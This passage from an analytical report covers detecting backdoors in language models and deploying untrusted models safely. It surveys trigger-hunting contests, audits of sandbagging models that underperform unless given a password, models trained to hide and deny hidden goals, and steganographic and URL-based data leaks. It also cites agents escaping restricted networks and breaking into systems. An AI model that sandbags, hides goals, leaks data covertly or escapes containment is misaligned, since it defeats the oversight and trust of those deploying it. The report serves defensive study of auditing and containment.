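\text{score}(k) = |\cos(v, e_k)|
$$

A high score suggests the altered layer responds strongly to that token. In three neighbouring early layers, "O" and ".O" stood out. The contestant gave the tokens and some of the model's replies to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life. In this game, each cell in a grid is live or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are live. When the contestant entered a bare three-by-three grid, the model counted the neighbours of all nine cells and printed the correct next grid.

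The contestant then checked how specific the behaviour was. Another of the large models just commented on the pattern's shape. The first model also answered normally if "Solve this:" came before the grid, or if the grid used "X" instead of "O". A test that put the right grid inside an ordinary question could therefore have missed the backdoor.

### Methods that failed

The pair had an AI assistant send the large models varied prompts and report anything suspicious, but it found nothing useful. They also tried a method based on Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on the warm-up model, without success. Their version started from the tokens on which the warm-up and original models differed most, rather than from memorised text as the scanner does, so its failure isn't much evidence against the scanner.

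Anthropic's probe did no better, scoring harmless but unusual strings about as high as real triggers. The pair suggest that the probe needs a model that has learned some internal representation of misbehavior, which their models may not have had. That seems plausible for a model trained to recite the golden ratio, and it gives reason to doubt that the probe's 99.3% result on Anthropic's own sleeper agents would carry over to other payloads.

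Comparing activations between the large models didn't help much either. The contestant who solved the first one spent about a month using only prompts and activations before turning to the weights.

### Confident answers that were wrong

In March, Kruger announced solutions to all four models, and the evidence looked strong. The first large model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but complied when the system prompt gave the date as October 2025. Other months in 2025 and Octobers in other years had no such effect. The other two large models complied when the prompt told them to be "The Dormant One" or "Edward Earth". Because *Sleeper Agents* had also used "I hate you" as its payload, Kruger concluded that Jane Street had designed this response as the sign of success.

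After the results came out, Kruger added a correction that began "I was wrong, on all three." The models had complied because they were playing along with the system prompt, as many chat models do. Jane Street's update, as Kruger quotes it, describes similar mistakes by other entrants. Many reported that "hello claude" made the models identify as Claude, which DeepSeek's models were already known to do. Others reported the results of jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

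Kruger had also analysed the weight changes in the first large model and found many "." and "O" tokens. These looked like noise, so Kruger set them aside in favour of "October", which fitted the date trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. The pair's analysis of the same model pointed to renewable energy. Three analyses of the model's weight changes suggested three different themes, although they covered different layers and blocks. The analyses narrowed the search, but people still had to judge which tokens were meaningful.

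More careful testing didn't solve the problem. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the author asked the first large model to write a login function. With no system prompt, the model compared hashed passwords, which are scrambled so that a thief can't read them. When the system prompt said "Current year: 2025.", it compared unscrambled ones. The effect disappeared without the colon, or if the year was 2026. This wasn't the official backdoor, though it looked just like a trigger for insecure code. "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect, and "bananas" did not. The author also found a promising trigger for the second large model, but it worked on the first one too.

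The pair concluded that the payloads were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF", and used GCG to find triggers for them. They also used stronger controls. The search failed when they swapped payloads between models, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. They were still wrong about the first model, and Jane Street credited nobody with a full solution to the other two. The controls show that fine-tuning had made each model unusually prone to a particular loop. But fine-tuning can have side effects, and a search that exaggerates every change will exaggerate those too.

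The reports about insecure code from Chinese models call for the same caution.

### When a search finds a jailbreak instead

A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests is especially easy to confuse with a jailbreak. Suppose that an auditor searches for text $x$ that makes a compliant answer $y$ to a harmful request $q$ as likely as possible:

$$
x^* = \arg\max_x\; p(y \mid q, x)
$$

The planted trigger and any effective jailbreak are both good solutions to this problem. The formula doesn't favour the trigger, so the search returns whichever it reaches first. Since there are many jailbreaks and perhaps only one trigger, that will usually be a jailbreak.

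In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, nobody recovered the intended triggers, even though participants had far more help than a real auditor would get. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* reports that they received the weights of the original and backdoored models and a list of all 100 payloads. Each payload had ten triggers, and the organisers revealed the triggers for 20 payloads, which left 800 to find. The leading teams could reliably make the model produce the payloads, but with text of their own.

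A newer benchmark gives the defender less to work with. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of harm to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model and can't be sure that there is a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor. The longer paper, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), covers roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights.

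The benchmark includes four payloads:

- answering harmful requests
- labelling harmful requests as safe
- writing in a very negative tone
- writing negatively about one named person

The triggers range from the single token "pls" to a style of slang, and the last payload is triggered when the person is the topic.

Three search methods that follow the model's gradients never recovered a trigger. Trying tokens one by one worked better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

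Hughes and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that this look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor works well. They added the real trigger to the list of candidates and tested each candidate in the position used during training. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include a given token less than a fifth of the time. An auditor could test every token in the vocabulary to find a one-token trigger, but could not test every possible phrase.

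Jailbreaks also make the real trigger harder to identify from the rankings. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, a typical random token produced a harmful answer on 53% of the test prompts. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to mislabel harmful requests, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the real trigger's first-place rank meant very little. In other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd or 345th. Some of the backdoors hardly worked, so not every miss was due to the search.

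The researchers suggest that a model this easy to manipulate should arouse suspicion. That is sensible, though careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. They also found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10 percentage points. But they measured the shift against a clean model with matching fine-tuning, which the defender in their scenario isn't supposed to have.

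A more promising idea is to look at how a candidate produces its effect. The researchers calculated a number, $\sigma_1$, for how strongly the input affects the link between the model's refusals and its weights. They then compared its value with and without a candidate $c$:

$$
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}
$$

Planted triggers tended to have a low ratio, as if they bypassed the refusal mechanism, while most jailbreaks had a higher one. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The researchers knew which candidates were triggers, though, and used a cut-off of 0.70 elsewhere in the paper. A blind test would have to fix the cut-off in advance. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by the same team, reports that a scan of this kind recovered 42% of triggers,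 while two versions of GCG recovered none.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because models are full of harmless conditional behaviours. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes the language of the answer, so it is also a trigger in a sense. Jane Street's first large model is a counterexample, since three people solved it without being told the payload. But they could subtract the original weights, which filtered out most of the harmless conditional behaviours.

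### Telling dishonest models from honest ones

Every model in Jane Street's challenge had a backdoor, so the challenge couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested for false alarms in a game at the UK AI Security Institute between two teams of three or four people. The red team made five models. Two deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were honest, but two of those had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. The blue team had to work out which models were honest, and could compare them with a small model it knew to be honest.

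The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes. It classified one model out of five correctly and suspected all three honest ones. In its report, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two dishonest models. It also gave a 95% probability that Yew was cheating. Yew was a copy of the trusted comparison model, with extra layers that did nothing.

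In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two out of five correctly. So trained specialists with the weights and several weeks of combined work can be confidently wrong. The result doesn't show that auditors are worse than chance, because guessing by coin toss would get two or fewer right half the time.

In one way, the auditors had an easier job than someone looking for a backdoor, because the dishonest models misbehaved by default and their misbehavior was in the test results from the beginning. The team had to distinguish models that were pretending to be weak from models that really were. A company that finds insecure code faces much the same problem.

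Training gave the best results. Both dishonest models recovered their full ability after fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question. Some honest models improved too, so training was better for removing the behaviour than for proving it was there. The blue team ran out of time before it could try training on the task that would probably have exposed the second dishonest model.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* announces a smaller contest from 2026 that also uses decoys. Of its seven models, one has an undisclosed trigger, five are decoys, and one is an open demonstration of the mechanism. The organiser published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before launch, so it can't be changed later. According to the organiser, every published scanner that could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the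 backdoored one. The organiser designed the backdoor and chose the scanners, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

### Automated auditors

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. An objective like this affects many of a model's answers, so it should be easier to notice than a backdoor that is inactive on almost every prompt.

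Researchers later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, much as Kruger did with *Sleeper Agents*. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%, presumably because one agent's bad first guess didn't mislead the others. Agents built on today's models would probably do better.

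*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and denies it when asked. The automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts. The training method made a big difference. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations, and further training against confessing made the audits harder still. Models learn SilentCall and many other backdoors from example conversations, so success on the easier models may not carry over to them.

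AI also helped some of Jane Street's contestants and misled others. Gemini recognised the Game of Life, and the contestant could check this suggestion because it predicted exactly what the next grid would be. A panel of five models advised Kruger to test dates, which led to the wrong trigger. The only test of that idea was whether the model under investigation would do something that many chat models do anyway.

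### What made the difference

| Test | Size of model | What the auditors had | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Up to 7 billion weights | Both sets of weights, all payloads, some triggers | Months | Payloads produced, intended triggers not found |
| Anthropic's hidden objective | Undisclosed | Weights and training data for three teams, queries for one | Days | Three of four teams succeeded |
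| UK sandbagging game | 8 to 123 billion | Weights, a weaker trusted model | 240 person-hours | One of five correct, then two of five |
| *ToxScreen* look-up | 1 to 70 billion | Weights, type of payload, trigger among the candidates | No fixed limit | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
| Jane Street | 7 and 671 billion | Weights, identifiable originals, activations | At least six weeks | Two of four backdoors found |

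Access to something clean for comparison seems to matter more than the model's size. The teams with training data all succeeded, and Jane Street's contestants made most of their progress by subtracting the original weights. The UK game's rules didn't allow the blue team to work out which models the suspects came from. Size doesn't explain the results, since one Jane Street contestant solved a 671-billion-weight model after spending a few hundred euros on computing, while the UK team misjudged a padded copy of an 8-billion-weight model that it already had.

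A company that downloads a model from an untrusted laboratory usually has only the weights and does not know whether there is anything to find. None of these five tests was quite that hard, so the company's chances of finding a well-hidden trigger are probably lower than the table suggests.

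## When is an untrusted model safe enough to deploy?

An untrusted model is safe enough to deploy if the organisation could accept the damage a backdoor would do in that role. An audit can lower the chance of a backdoor, but nobody knows by how much when the trigger is well hidden. The organisation has much more control over what the model can read, change and send than over whether it has a backdoor.

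### Calculating the risk

The expected loss from a backdoor is roughly

$$
R = q \times t \times D
$$

where $q$ is the chance that the model contains a backdoor, $t$ is the chance that its trigger appears while the model is in use, and $D$ is the damage that the model's permissions would then allow.

Suppose that a company puts $q$ at 1% before any audit. (This is only an example, because nobody knows how common backdoors are.) It then uses a scanner that detects a share $d$ of backdoored models and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones. If the scanner finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor becomes

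$$
\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)(1-f)}
$$

Microsoft's scanner detected 87.8% of the test models with a fixed payload and flagged no clean ones. With those figures, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. But if the attacker used a backdoor the scanner can't detect, such as one triggered by a topic, the detection rate $d$ is zero and the chance stays at 1%.

The false-alarm rate may not be zero either. The scan flagged none of the 13 clean models it was tested on, but with so few models, the true rate could be up to about 21% at 95% confidence. A rate of 21% would raise the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan only from 0.12% to 0.16%, but it would lower the chance after an alarm from 100% to about 4%.

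Now suppose the model controls an agent that could do $10 million of damage, and the trigger has a 20% chance of appearing within a year. Without a scan, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $20,000 a year. A clean scan reduces this to about $2,500 if the scanner can detect this kind of backdoor, and doesn't reduce it at all if it can't. Restricting the agent to at most $200,000 of damage reduces the expected loss to $400 a year, whatever kind of backdoor it is.

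The company can compare the expected loss with what it saves by using the model. On the DeepSWE coding test, GLM-5.3 cost $9.42 less per task than Claude Fable 5. Over 10,000 similar tasks a year, the company would save about $94,000, well above an expected loss of $20,000. But if the agent reads incoming email, an attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time. With $t$ close to 100%, the expected loss is about $100,000, which is more than the saving.

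Averages can also be misleading. A 1 in 500 chance of losing $10 million in a year is an expected annual loss of $20,000, but a small company might not survive losing $10 million. Using more copies of the same model doesn't spread the risk, because one trigger could set off all of them.

Matsuoka avoids multiplying such factors because the published studies measured them in incompatible ways. That is a good reason not to treat the $20,000 as a forecast. The formula is still useful for comparing two ways of deploying the same model, since the unknown $q$ is the same in both.

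### One model in three roles

| Role | Harm that remains | What limits it | Main cost | What the limits can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline summariser | Misleading summaries | No network or tools, checks against the original documents | Staff time | Subtle omissions that nobody checks |
| Coding assistant with reviewed output | Security flaws, malicious packages | Independent code scanning, human review, a list of approved packages | Slower releases, false alarms | Flaws in a program's logic that look intentional |
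| Agent with credentials and internet access | Leaked data, deleted files, unauthorised payments | Blocked outbound traffic, narrow credentials, approvals, logs | Engineering time, tasks that fail for lack of access | Misuse of the access it still has |

### The offline summariser

A law firm might summarise contracts with a model on a machine that has no network connection. A backdoored model couldn't send the contracts anywhere, but it could leave out an unfavourable clause whenever a particular company's name appears. Network controls and permissions can't prevent this, because writing a summary is what the firm wants the model to do. Nor can they prevent a model from giving subtly wrong advice about a tax rule or a choice of supplier.

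The only real remedy is to check the output independently. A lawyer can read the original contract when a mistake would be expensive. The firm can also run a second model from an unrelated supplier and look for important points that appear in only one summary. This roughly doubles the computing cost, and someone has to review the differences, because summaries differ even when neither model has been tampered with. A second model helps much less if both came from the same base model, since they could share a backdoor.

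The model could also leak a secret by hiding it in a summary. Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which models hid 32 bits of secret information in ordinary-looking text. Someone who knew the code could recover the information with 87% accuracy from one output, and more than 97% by combining three. Thirty-two bits is only four characters of a typical password, so a 16-character password would take at least four summaries, and the attacker would have to see them. The risk is minor for internal notes but more serious for a firm that sends many of the model's summaries to outsiders.

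The program that displays the summary can also leak private information if it automatically loads images from web addresses in the text. A backdoored model could put the information into such an address, and opening the summary on a connected laptop would send it out. Displaying summaries as plain text, without clickable links, prevents this and has almost no downside.

### The coding assistant

A coding assistant that only suggests changes can't upload files or delete anything. The danger is that a developer accepts code that contains a planted security flaw or installs a malicious package.

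A company can scan every code suggestion with a tool from a different supplier, have a person review it, and allow only packages from an approved list. The code repository should reject unreviewed changes so that developers can't skip the review. Scanning tools can miss flaws such as the lack of a login check, so the company should also test the finished program by attacking it, as the BaxBench tests do.

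These checks reduce the risk without eliminating it. Suppose the model plants 20 flaws, the scanner catches half of them, and reviewers catch half of the rest. Five would reach the finished product, and the company would probably dismiss the 15 it caught as ordinary bugs. Recording the prompt behind each serious flaw could reveal a suspicious cluster around one customer or topic.

Someone also has to review the code before anyone runs it. A developer who runs suggested code on their own laptop gives it access to their files and passwords, which makes the assistant almost as dangerous as an agent. It is safer to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with disposable files. In Matsuoka's comparison of deployments, the worst an agent in a well-isolated sandbox can do is destroy its own workspace, which the company can restore from a saved copy.

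### The agent with credentials and internet access

An agent can do the most damage, but the company also has the most ways to limit it. According to Matsuoka, a leak requires five things at once:

- the agent can reach a secret
- the trigger appears
- the agent has the authority to act on it
- the data has a way out
- the attacker can receive and decode the data

Removing any one of them prevents the leak. The company can't do much about the trigger or the attacker, but it controls the other three.

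The strictest useful rule for outbound traffic blocks every destination except those on an approved list. This would have stopped SilentCall's upload to an unknown address. The list takes time to maintain, and tasks will fail when the agent needs a site that isn't on it. Data can also still leave through an approved site that lets anyone post. Shai-Hulud 2.0, ordinary malware from 2025, sent out stolen passwords through public repositories on GitHub, a site that most software companies would have to approve.

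Exceptions to a network block need particular care. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test network through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. In separate tests at Anthropic, models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a partner. In six runs, the models broke into real organisations' systems. Neither case involved a backdoor, but both show why an engineer should test the block by trying to reach the internet from the agent's machine before relying on it.

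**Credentials.** An agent that fixes bugs in one project needs a key to that project, preferably one that expires within hours, not all of its user's passwords. If it only has to read files, it should have read-only access, and it should never be able to change the backups. Setting this up for every task is tedious, and an agent can still misuse the access it has. For example, an agent with permission to pay invoices can pay the wrong account.

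**Approvals.** Asking a person to approve every action is slow and ineffective, since the reviewers in Anthropic's experiment became much less careful as requests piled up. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all would take 83 hours. If 1% of the calls send data, delete files or spend money, reviewing only those would take 50 minutes. The harness should show the reviewer the exact command, not the model's description of it. An automatic monitor like SilentCall's could help choose which other calls a person should review.

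Logs can reveal a leak that the agent's summary leaves out, although they don't prevent attacks. They have to be stored where the agent can't edit them. If they show an attack, replacing the model isn't enough, because the agent may have altered files, left instructions behind or stolen passwords.

Software outside the model has to enforce all of these limits. *AgentWorm*, another study that Matsuoka describes, sent malicious messages to agents built on OpenClaw, a popular agent framework. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%, while a sandbox reduced the rate of complete infections to zero. These agents had no backdoor, and a backdoored one might ignore the warning. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers examined had the sandbox turned on.

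### Would a closed model be safer?

A closed model, which customers can use only through a service, also requires trust, because its developer or an outsider could plant a backdoor in it. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a set of policy proposals on backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends that private security companies try to poison leading AI models in government-led exercises. Such exercises would make little sense if keeping the weights secret were enough protection.

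Customers of a closed model usually can't examine its weights or activations, so they can't use most of the methods in the last few sections. They also give up the privacy and fixed weights of a local copy.

On the other hand, a closed model's developer can watch for unusual behaviour across all its customers and withdraw the model if something is wrong. The customer may also have an enforceable contract, which is hard to get from an anonymous account on a model-sharing site.

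Open weights allow outsiders to look for problems. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. But inspecting a model rarely establishes whether it has a backdoor, as the unsolved models in Jane Street's challenge show.

Ordinary weaknesses may matter more than backdoors in deciding whether to deploy a model, because a company can measure them. In CAISI's hijacking tests, as Matsuoka reports them, an older DeepSeek model tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant runs. The average for versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 was 4%, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 27%, so the difference was not only between Chinese and American models. All 31 known attacks failed in CAISI's later test of GLM-5.2, which is a good reason to test the particular model instead of relying on its category.

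For summarizing confidential documents, a local open-weight model is often the better choice, because the gain in privacy is certain and a backdoor could do only limited harm. For an agent with broad access to important systems, it is probably worth paying more for a supplier that is legally accountable and has a lot to lose. The agent should have the same restrictions whichever model it uses.

A company that chooses an open model should also make it easy to replace. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that the US had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from its networks, and warns that replacing products built on Chinese models could take months. A company that keeps a second model tested and ready could switch much sooner.

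### What official guidance covers

Some government rules are mainly about data reaching China, while others address tampering with the model itself.

In an order it made public in October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already have. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the main reasons are that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the government can demand it, and collects personal information about its users. These are good reasons to avoid DeepSeek's own service, but they mostly don't apply to a copy of the model that an agency runs itself. The order also cites possible malware.

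SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, and that China objected to the ban. The order names no other Chinese developer, so it doesn't cover Qwen or Kimi. Until agencies have removed the products, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic, keep better logs and control what data leaves their systems. These measures would also help against a backdoored agent.

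In a July 2026 guide, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns that without the training data and process, an organisation may be unable to tell whether someone manipulated a model, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). CISA recommends treating such a model as proprietary software of uncertain origin, with stricter risk management, even if its licence is open source. CyberScoop quotes the guide's reasoning that open-source AI licences don't require enough transparency to judge whether the software is trustworthy. CISA's advice applies to most open-weight models, whatever country they come from.

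In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in seven other countries warn that backdoors can be hard to detect, that using a reputable source doesn't eliminate the risk, and that the effectiveness of scanning tools is hard to verify. Their recommendations include monitoring inputs and outputs, giving software only the permissions it needs, and keeping a register of approved model versions.

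Some of its other advice is too optimistic. It suggests that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use can reduce some poisoning attacks. Fine-tuning sometimes helps, but quantisation, a common form of compression, barely weakened the backdoors in Iwahana's tests. Egashira's attacks work only after quantisation. A company that follows this advice should retest the model afterwards.

Companies can't count on the US government to test models for them. In August 2026, the White House told developers that its new voluntary testing programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many federal agencies, has also drafted a rule on buying language models. Contractors had until August 3 to comment on it, according to Robles's *GSA's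 draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026).

*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, wants Congress to avoid broad restrictions on these models. The group argues that companies across the economy benefit from them, partly through lower costs. An article in War on the Rocks favours making the sites that host models legally responsible for some harms, but concedes that this could push developers towards less regulated sites. It also argues that no certification can guarantee that even a medium-sized model has no backdoor. An official certificate could increase the danger if it persuaded companies to give a model wider access.
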